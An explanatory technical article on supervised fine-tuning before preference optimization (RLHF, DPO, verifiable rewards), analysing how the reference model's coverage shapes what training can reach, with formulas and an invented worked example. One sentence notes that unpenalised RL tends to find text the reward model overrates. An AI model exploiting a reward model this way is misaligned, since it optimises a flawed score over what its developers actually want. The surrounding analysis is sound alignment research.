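# Training on demonstrations before preference optimization: how it widens or narrows what the reference model can produce

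## The training pipeline and the three jobs of the reference model

To turn a language model into an assistant, developers usually start with a base model, which only continues text, and fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses that someone wrote or selected as examples of what the model should do. They then train it on judgments of which responses are better, a step called preference optimization. One explanation for this order is coverage, which is roughly how much probability a model gives to the responses that a better model would give. If a good response almost never comes up, nobody can judge it and training cannot reinforce it. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can make such responses common enough to judge and reinforce, but it can also make other good responses rarer, including some that are better than anything in the demonstrations.

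### From the base model to the fine-tuned model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in view of the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model $\pi_\theta$ a policy, and "model" and "policy" mean the same thing in this field.

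Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to make a very large body of text as probable as possible. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the result an objective mismatch, because the model is trained to match the statistics of the corpus, while a user wants help with a particular task. For example, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common in its training text. A direct answer also has some probability, but so do many other plausible continuations.

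Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shifts that balance. Developers minimize the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated responses,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{demo}}}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{demo}}$ is the set of demonstrations. This is the pretraining loss on different data, except that developers normally leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model trains on answering and not on predicting what users type. The loss is large wherever the model gives a demonstrated response very little probability, and it falls as that probability rises. Responses outside the demonstrations do not appear in it at all. But the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one, so whatever the demonstrated responses gain must come from the rest, and the loss does not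 specify which of the rest should pay.

Most later work descends from the recipe for InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on its GPT-3 model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations from contractors and trained the model on them for sixteen passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after the first pass, but they continued because further passes still improved people's ratings of the model's answers. Datasets have since grown much larger. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses around a million examples at this stage, most of them written by other language models, according to Lambert.

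### From comparisons to a reward

A demonstration shows one acceptable answer but not what makes it better than another. A comparison adds that information. As Sebastian Raschka points out, it shows only that the chosen response is better than the rejected one under the labelers' criteria, not that the chosen response is the best available or that the rejected one is bad.

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine model responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses gives six pairs and ranking nine gives thirty-six, so the 33,000 prompts in this dataset produced far more than 33,000 comparisons. The labels were noisy, as the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

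To turn comparisons into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and the difference in rewards sets the chance that a labeler prefers one response to another:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a reward gap of 2 gives the higher-reward response about an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

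Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score. For each pair of a preferred response $y_w$ and a less preferred response $y_l$, they minimize $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $\phi$ are the reward model's parameters. The reward model can then score any response, including ones no labeler has seen, but its scores are less trustworthy the more a response differs from those in the comparisons.

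### The penalized objective and its solution

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model samples responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left to itself this procedure tends to find text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

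$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average, over responses sampled from the trained model, of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and large when the trained model often produces responses that the reference model rarely produces. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

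This objective has an exact solution, which a few steps of algebra produce. Both terms are averages over responses from $\pi$, so they combine into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

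For each prompt $x$, the quantity to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$. It is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A smaller $\beta$ makes the multipliers more unequal. The reward can only reweight responses the reference model can already produce, so a response with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero however high its reward.

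The formula describes an ideal end point. In practice, reinforcement learning trains only on the responses it samples rather than all possible ones. A response can therefore have high probability under $\pi^*$ and still have no effect on training, because the model never produced it.

### Skipping the reward model, and replacing the labelers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms of the closed form and solved for the reward:

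$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Write $s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for how far the log-probability of a response has risen above its value under the reference model. The loss is then

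$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over the preference pairs in the dataset.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and samples no new responses. It also controls only the gap between the two responses' probabilities. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one faster, and that the freed probability may go to responses outside the dataset.

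For some tasks, a program can compute the reward without labelers, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. Developers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The penalized objective and its solution stay the same, with the program's result as $r$, but the Bradley-Terry step is no longer needed. *WildTrace* (2026) gives a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training, that also includes a KL penalty toward a reference policy. Some training runs with verifiable rewards omit the penalty, and the closed form then no longer describes the target.

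Current open recipes use these methods in sequence. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the pipelines of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, a later model family from the same institute, as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports a separate reinforcement learning run that starts directly from the base model. Some newer pipelines start with general SFT, train several specialist models from the result, and merge their skills into one final model. Lambert finds that recipes now vary more than they used to.

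### Three jobs, usually one model

In Rafailov and colleagues' account of standard RLHF, the SFT model has three jobs. It gives the trained model its initial parameters, serves as the anchor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the penalty, and generates the responses that labelers compare. Because one model does all three, it is easy to speak of "the reference model" as if the jobs were inseparable, and writers who make claims about what SFT contributes often don't make clear which job they mean.

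As the starting point, the reference model determines which responses reinforcement learning samples first, and so which can earn a reward early on. As the anchor, it sets the penalty for making a good response common, even after the model being trained has begun to produce it. As the source of comparisons, it determines which kinds of responses the reward model has training data on or, in DPO, which responses appear in the loss at all.

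Developers already split the jobs, most often by changing the source of the responses. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from SFT models but some from models already trained with PPO. In part of the Olmo 3 preference data, the model in training wrote neither response. For 125,000 pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, uses an existing reward model and takes only the prompts from a public preference dataset, so the reward model scores the current model's own responses during training.

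Many people who use DPO take their preference pairs from a public dataset and have no access to the model that generated the responses, so their reference model may not match it. When they introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues proposed handling this case by first fitting the reference model to the preferred responses in the dataset, which brings it closer to the unknown source model.

The anchor changes less often. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines it as a frozen snapshot, typically taken after SFT and before any reinforcement learning. In PPO's original form, the reference was instead the policy from the previous update. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) draws this contrast in arguing that the field has neglected the question of which model should be the anchor. An earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint sometimes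 takes the role, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) covers versions of DPO with a moving reference and versions with none. *Pre-DPO* (2025) separates the anchor from the starting point. It runs preference optimization once, then uses the resulting model as the reference for another round that starts from a different model.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the possible responses to a prompt fall into three kinds. Kind A is mediocre. Kind B is good, and the demonstrations contain it. Kind C is the best, but no demonstrator wrote one. The rewards and probabilities below are invented, and each probability is the total for all responses of that kind.

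| Kind of response | Reward | Base model | SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: mediocre | 0 | 0.989 | 0.3000 |
| B: good, demonstrated | 1 | 0.010 | 0.6999 |
| C: best, never demonstrated | 2 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Fine-tuning has turned B from a rare kind of response into the most common one, which is what the SFT loss rewards. It has also reduced C's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001. That drop was not necessary, since A had more than enough probability to supply everything B gained. The example assumes the drop, and the SFT loss does not rule it out.

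## What it means for a model to cover a behavior

In the invented example, fine-tuning raised coverage by some measures and lowered it by others. Researchers use "coverage" for at least four measures: whether the model gives a response any probability at all, how heavily it underweights that response compared with a better model, how many draws it needs to produce a good response, and how much of a better model's output it badly underweights.

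### Possible responses and reachable ones

A model's support is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. In the closed-form solution, a response with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models almost never give a probability of zero, however, because their final step is a softmax, which turns a score $z_v$ for each token into the probability $\exp(z_v)/\sum_u \exp(z_u)$, and the exponential of a finite number is always positive. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, a study of reinforcement learning with checked rewards, point out that every finite response therefore has a positive probability unless the sampling rules forbid it. Sampling rules that discard all but the most likely tokens at each step, for example, do produce zeros.

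So a correct proof and a page of random characters both belong to the support of any softmax model, and literal support cannot separate a good reference model from a bad one. What matters in practice is whether a response turns up in the number of samples that the developer can afford. If each draw produces it with probability $s$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent draws is

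$$1-(1-s)^n$$

When $s$ is far below $1/n$, the chance of seeing the response in $n$ samples is roughly $ns$, so it will probably not appear. When people say that fine-tuning a softmax model "creates support" for a behavior, they can only mean that it makes the behavior reachable within some sampling budget that was previously too small.

Suppose a training run draws 16 responses to each prompt. The base model then produces at least one B with probability $1-0.99^{16}$, or about 15%, and at least one C with probability 1.6%. The SFT model almost surely produces at least one B, but it produces at least one C with probability only 0.16%.

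Preference methods need responses that differ in quality, because a comparison between equally good responses provides no information about which qualities are better. A pair drawn from the base model contains both A and B with probability $2 \times 0.989 \times 0.010$, or about 2%. For the SFT model, the probability is $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.6999$, or about 42%. In 10,000 comparisons from each model, labelers would see about 200 such pairs from the base model and 4,200 from the SFT model. The expected number of pairs containing both B and C is only 0.2 for the base model and 1.4 for the SFT model, so a reward model would have almost no direct evidence that C is better than B.

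### Ratios, draws and the coverage profile

Theorists usually measure coverage against a target, meaning some better model $\pi^*$ that training is trying to reach. The most common measure is the largest ratio of target probability to reference probability:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\pi^*) = \max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A value of 1 means the reference model matches the target, and a value of 1,000 means some response is 1,000 times less likely under the reference model than under the target. Because this measures the worst case, one badly underweighted response to one prompt can determine the value, even if the target rarely produces that response.

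Coverage can also be measured by the expected number of draws needed to get an optimal response, averaged over prompts. If $Y^*(x)$ is the set of optimal responses to a prompt $x$, the expected number for that prompt is $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y^*(x)\mid x)$. This measure requires deciding which responses count as optimal, but it doesn't require a target distribution. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) similarly describe coverage as the probability mass that a model places on high-quality responses. The average is sensitive to hard prompts and may be far from the number for any individual prompt. If half the prompts need 2 draws and the other half need 10,000, the average is 5,001.

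The coverage profile avoids letting a few extreme cases decide everything. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it for a target $\pi$ and a model $\hat\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This coverage measure is the share of the target's responses that the model underweights by a factor of at least $N$, so a lower value means better coverage. The number $N$ stands for a sampling budget, since a response that the model underweights tenfold is still easy to find with a thousand draws.

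Suppose the target produces B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time, and all the models divide each kind's probability among its responses in the same way. The base model then underweights B by a factor of 80 and C by a factor of 200. The SFT model underweights B by a factor of only 1.14, but C by a factor of 2,000.

| Measure | Base model | SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives C some probability | yes | yes |
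| Chance of at least one B in 16 draws | 15% | almost 100% |
| Chance of at least one C in 16 draws | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Average draws until B or C appears | 91 | 1.4 |
| Average draws until C appears | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Largest target-to-model ratio | 200 | 2,000 |
| Coverage profile at N = 16 (lower is better) | 100% | 20% |
| Coverage profile at N = 500 (lower is better) | 0% | 20% |

The SFT model has much better coverage when the budget is small, and the base model does when it is large. A claim that fine-tuning "improves coverage" is therefore incomplete without a target and a budget.

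### Why pass@k stands in for the coverage profile

Researchers usually can't compute the coverage profile outside invented examples. Chen and colleagues note that it depends on the target's exact probabilities, which are unknown when the target is, for example, the process that produced a body of human text. Distillation is an exception because the target is another model whose probabilities researchers can read directly.

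For tasks with checkable answers, researchers instead use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Pass@k is closely related mathematically to $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. Best-of-N sampling draws about $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that its success rate falls short of the target's by an amount of the same order as $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

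They also trained small models on a graph reasoning task and tracked them through training. The KL divergence from the data distribution kept improving while the coverage profile sometimes got worse, and at large $N$ the profile predicted pass@N better. This makes sense because the KL divergence averages the log-ratio between target and model, while the profile measures how often that ratio is very large.

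Coverage also carries over from one target to another, which matters when demonstrations are imperfect. Suppose that demonstrators solve a task 10% of the time, and that the model underweights a share $\varepsilon$ of their responses by a factor of $N/10$ or more. If the target is only the correct responses, each becomes ten times as probable as it was among all the demonstrations, so the model underweights at most a share $10\varepsilon$ of them by a factor of $N$ or more. Demonstrators who are often wrong can therefore still provide useful coverage, although the bounds on sampling and error are ten times larger.

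Pass@k measures whether a model can solve a problem, but not how many of the good solutions it can reach. It also depends heavily on $k$. On a hard graph-coloring task, Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that a base model answered 12% of questions correctly with one attempt and all of them with 2,048. Failing every attempt doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since zero successes in 8,192 attempts is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success probability of about 0.04%. Open-ended requests judged by human preference have no checker, so one would first have to decide how good a response must be to count as a success.

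### Why optimization depends on coverage

The argument for coverage is that a very unlikely response rarely appears among the samples, and a response that does not appear receives no judgment and therefore no reinforcement.

The claim about sampling is simple arithmetic if the samples come from the model itself and nobody steers them. The claim about judgments is also solid. In RLHF it applies twice, first when labelers compare sampled responses and again when the reward model scores new samples. In DPO with a public dataset, the coverage of the models that wrote the pairs matters instead.

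The claim about reinforcement is the weakest of the three. An absent response contributes nothing to the update, but the model uses the same parameters for every response, so an update for one also changes the probabilities of others.

Experiments with checked rewards suggest that these side effects usually favor responses that were already likely. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that training mainly reinforces responses with high probability under the base model, whether or not they are correct. When correct solutions have low probability, training tends to strengthen the base model's most confident answer, even if it is wrong. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines the token positions where training changed the next-token distribution most. With the DAPO training method, only about 5% of the trained model's top tokens at those positions had a probability below 1% in the base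 model. With the SimpleRL method, almost none did.

That token-level result leaves more room for new behavior than it may seem to, because a response can consist entirely of plausible tokens and still be very unlikely as a whole. If a response depends on twenty decisions and each has a 50% chance of being right, all twenty will be right about once in a million draws. Training can gradually raise each of those chances, but only if partial successes earn some reward or the same decisions come up in easier problems.

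### How a response can gain without being sampled

*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows, again for checked rewards, that when training penalizes a sampled token, most of the probability it loses goes to the alternatives that are already the most likely. If A, B and C in the running example are three tokens at a single step and training penalizes a sampled A, the update lowers A's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. In the base model, B and C both become more likely, though B's percentage gain is nearly twice C's. In the SFT model, B takes all of the probability that A loses, plus a little of C's. Penalizing bad responses can therefore make an unsampled response more likely or less likely, and the quality of that response doesn't affect which happens.

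Generalization is a more useful exception, because the judgments then provide information about responses that nobody sampled. In a simulation of preference learning, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, gave each of 100 possible responses 16 numerical features and a hidden reward that depended linearly on those features. They generated 10,000 preference pairs from only 50 of the responses, excluding the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning still made the best response more likely, even as the preferred responses in the training data became less likely. The 50 responses varied along all 16 features, so the comparisons were enough to work out the missing response's reward.

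After the shared features were removed, learning about one response gave no information about any other. DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but without regard to their rewards. Generalization can therefore make up for missing coverage of a particular response, as long as the data cover the features that make it good.

The same thing can happen across prompts. Suppose C is a general habit, such as checking an answer before giving it, and appears with the same probability for every prompt. Over 10,000 prompts with 16 draws each, the base model would produce C about 160 times and the SFT model about 16 times. Reinforcing the habit on the prompts where it appears could make it more common on all the others. The number of draws that matters is then the total for the training run, not the 16 for a single prompt, so C is much easier to reach than the table suggests.

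Some evidence suggests that models do gain in this way, though not often. Wu, Xuan and colleagues compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with checked rewards, with the model it started from. The trained model solved 48 benchmark questions that the starting model never solved in hundreds or thousands of attempts. These were about 2% of the questions it solved, and it failed on a larger number that the starting model had solved. The starting model may also have had a small chance of solving some of the 48, which the sampling missed.

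### What deliberate exploration can and cannot save

The argument for coverage also assumes that the model simply samples from its current distribution. An algorithm could instead look for unusual responses on purpose. Before describing one, it helps to see how badly plain sampling can fail. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, study online DPO, which repeatedly samples two responses from the current model, obtains a preference between them and refits the model. They construct a problem with only two possible responses, one of which the reference model almost never produces. With constant probability, online DPO stays well short of the optimum for at least

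$$\tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

rounds. At $\beta = 0.01$ that is about 134,000 rounds of feedback to choose between two options. Sampling from the current model does not help, because the current model has no reason to try the rare response.

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) addresses this problem by adding one term to the DPO loss. The term lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference model, which pushes the policy toward other responses unless the preference data counteract this. The number of comparisons XPO needs depends on coverability, which is the coverage that the best possible sampling distribution would provide, regardless of the reference model. In the two-response problem, sampling both responses with equal probability is enough, because no policy can make either response more than twice as likely. In a small experiment, XPO performed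 as well as other versions of DPO while using less preference data.

If exploration removes the need for a good reference model, then coverage by the reference is a convenience and not a requirement. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that this is right for the amount of feedback but wrong for computation. They consider linear softmax policies, which have the form

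$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ features of the response and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. This roughly corresponds to training only the last layer of a network. The algorithm has no list of possible responses. It learns about them only through a sampling oracle, which returns a response and its features each time the algorithm asks for a draw. The authors count draws separately from reward judgments, since a draw may cost a fraction of a cent while a judgment may take an expert's time. Their main analysis uses numerical rewards, but they say that their algorithms extend readily to preferences.

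In this setting, some problems force any algorithm to make at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\pi^*),\; \exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\right)\right\}$$

draws, unless it asks for judgments on a sizable fraction of all possible responses. Here $\pi^*$ is the optimum of the penalized objective and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The proof hides a single good response among a great many others. An algorithm can search through settings of $\theta$ until one happens to favor that response, which takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of features. Or it can draw from the reference model until the response appears, which takes about $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ draws. The result holds even if the algorithm may sample from any policy in the family, and it needs only one prompt.

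The exponential term is an upper bound that follows from the closed-form solution. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the penalized optimum can make a response at most $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$ times as likely as the reference model does. A strong penalty therefore keeps the required number of draws small, but only because it keeps the optimum close to the reference. In the running example, with the SFT model as the reference and $\beta = 1$, the largest ratio is only 3.4, and the optimum produces C just 0.03% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the largest ratio rises to about 7,600, and the optimum produces C 76% of the time. A low $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ means that the target is easy to reach, but the target may still rarely produce the best responses.

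Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference model but requests judgments only for pairs whose features differ in ways that earlier pairs did not cover, so the number of judgments depends on the number of features, not the number of draws. It then fits a reward estimate, draws more responses from the reference model, keeps those that score highly under the estimate, and has them judged to improve the estimate. The algorithm ignores the estimate wherever the first stage left it uncertain.

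| Method | Judgments | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | can grow with $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ | two draws per round and a tractable update |
| XPO | polynomial in $d$, whatever the reference covers | two draws per round, but an update that may be intractable |
| SpannerSampling | polynomial in $d$, whatever the reference covers | draws grow in proportion to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ |

XPO's extra term makes its loss non-convex, so there may be no efficient way to minimize it. Foster and colleagues prove that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm that explores only by sampling from linear softmax policies can keep both the number of judgments and the running time manageable, whatever loss it uses. SpannerSampling avoids the problem by filtering draws from the reference model, but the filtering continues after training, so producing a single response from the final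 policy can take around $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ draws.

These are worst-case results for a simplified family of models, and the paper describes extending them to nonlinear models as perhaps its most important open question. It also shows that the limit is less severe when an algorithm can explore step by step. For example, each token of a good response might be at most twice as likely under the target as under the reference, while the whole response of $H$ tokens is $2^H$ times as likely. If the target has a suitable step-by-step form and the algorithm can return to a partial response and continue from there, the limit depends on the token-level ratio instead of the much larger ratio for the whole response.

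Later work has clarified when plain sampling is good enough. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that an algorithm with no exploration bonus can learn efficiently from preferences, because the KL penalty keeps every candidate optimum within a bounded ratio of the reference. Their bound contains the factor $\exp(1/\beta)$, which grows from about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ to about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, so it does not contradict Xie and colleagues' result. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, compare plain sampling with deliberate exploration and find that plain sampling has better guarantees under a strong penalty, while exploration gains the advantage as the penalty weakens. The reference's coverage therefore matters most when developers want a model to move far from its reference.

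### Why fixed preference data need broader coverage

All the methods above collect new judgments during training. Standard DPO does not, and this changes how much the reference model has to cover. Song and colleagues compare two conditions. Global coverage requires that no possible policy gives any response more than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ times its reference probability. Since a policy could put all of its probability on a single response, the reference model must give every possible response, including nonsense, a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. Partial coverage applies the same requirement only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

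Offline contrastive methods, including DPO and the related identity preference optimization, provably need global coverage for a performance guarantee, while online RLHF needs only partial coverage. In both cases, the upper bound on the gap to the optimum is proportional to the coverage constant times the square root of the error in the learned rewards. The constant for partial coverage is never larger than the one for global coverage and can be far smaller.

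For example, suppose the reference model gives half its probability to each of two responses and none to a third, and the first two have equal rewards. DPO infers rewards from how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference. If training lowers the first two probabilities from 50% to 49.5% each, the inferred rewards are still almost exactly right. The remaining 1% goes to the third response, and nothing in the data corrects this because the data don't include that response. Since its reference probability is zero, the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. An online method with a KL penalty samples from the current model, so it would start to generate the third response and penalize it.

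The divergence is infinite only when the reference probability is exactly zero, which softmax models do not produce. With a tiny reference probability, the divergence would be finite and perhaps modest. The same mechanism still applies to real models, because the DPO loss limits the model's movement only on the responses in its dataset. Probability can therefore shift to responses outside it, where there is no data for either the reward or the penalty.

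Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, addresses this drift by adding a KL penalty to the DPO loss. It computes the DPO loss on the fixed preference pairs and estimates the penalty on fresh samples from the current model, which need no labels or reward model. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated HyPO's summaries above the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO's. The KL divergence from the reference model was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. On an 8-billion-parameter chat model, fine-tuning with DPO lowered the score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

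On summarization, HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, so its developers suggest that coverage may not account for the whole advantage of online training. A separate reward model, they say, may also generalize better than the rewards implicit in DPO. Later theory suggests that the coverage requirement can also be relaxed without fresh samples. Song and colleagues had conjectured that RLHF could not do well if the data covered only the optimal policy and not its neighbors. Wu, Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee under that narrower condition using only fixed data. Their method estimates preferences or rewards within fixed bounds, then finds the policy that maximizes the penalized objective for those estimates. The bounds ensure that the ratio of this policy's probabilities to the reference model's is limited everywhere, which standard DPO does not ensure.

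## Why developers train on demonstrations first, and what happens when they do not

Developers were training models on demonstrations first and rewards second years before anyone proved theorems about coverage. They gave several reasons for this order, only some of which concern how often a model produces good responses. The reason matters because a developer who can meet the same need another way may be able to skip training on demonstrations.

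Training on demonstrations first is also older than language-model assistants. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo (2016) first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by reinforcement learning against versions of itself. AlphaStar (2019), which played the video game StarCraft II, also began by imitating human games. Its developers penalized it for drifting from the policy it had learned by imitation, much as developers do in RLHF.

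The human games turned out to be unnecessary for Go. AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random play and beat the earlier program. Every game of Go has a winner, even when both sides play badly, so there is always something to reinforce. A language model that gives sixteen wrong answers to a mathematics problem, however, gets no reward for any of them. Human comparisons are closer to Go, since one of two bad responses is usually slightly better. But a model that learns only from such pairs has to improve in small steps.

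### Putting good responses within reach

The clearest statement of the coverage reason is in *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without becoming evasive. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which usually went along with harmful requests. They had it answer such a request, criticize its answer using a written principle, and rewrite the answer. They repeated the criticism and rewriting several times with randomly chosen principles, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final rewrites. They started reinforcement learning only after this step, with another model judging which of two responses was better.

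In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the main purpose of the supervised stage is to change the model's distribution of responses "to reduce the need for exploration and the total length of training" in the second stage. The helpful model, rather than a human, wrote the demonstrations. It could already produce a good refusal when shown its own bad answer and told to fix it, but it rarely did so on the first attempt. Fine-tuning made the rewritten answer a likely first attempt.

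Training on demonstrations first also made the comparisons more informative, since a reward model learns little about good refusals from two responses that both help the user break into a neighbor's wifi. Even if reinforcement learning would eventually find the good responses by itself, starting closer to them shortens training and saves computation.

### Format and instructions

The demonstrations for InstructGPT served the more basic purpose of making a text predictor answer instructions at all. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts with demonstrations, because users of the original GPT-3 seldom submitted plain instructions. Ouyang and colleagues then put an early fine-tuned model online, and people started sending it the kind of prompts the researchers needed. All of the roughly 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning came from customers. The demonstrations therefore also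 helped produce the prompts for the next stage, a benefit unrelated to coverage.

In the human evaluations, GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt did better, the SFT model did better still, and the models trained with RLHF did best. Labelers preferred the final 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, to the prompted GPT-3 in 71%, and to the SFT model in about 73%. These results show that preference optimization adds a lot after demonstrations, but the evaluations didn't test whether it needs them, because the reinforcement learning always started from a fine-tuned model.

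However, the recipe that made the SFT stage standard did not start PPO from the SFT model used in the comparisons, which gave the best answers after SFT. Ouyang and colleagues started from a model trained for only two passes over the demonstrations instead of sixteen, with 10% pretraining data mixed in, which they found helpful for PPO. They also used this lightly trained model as the anchor for the KL penalty.

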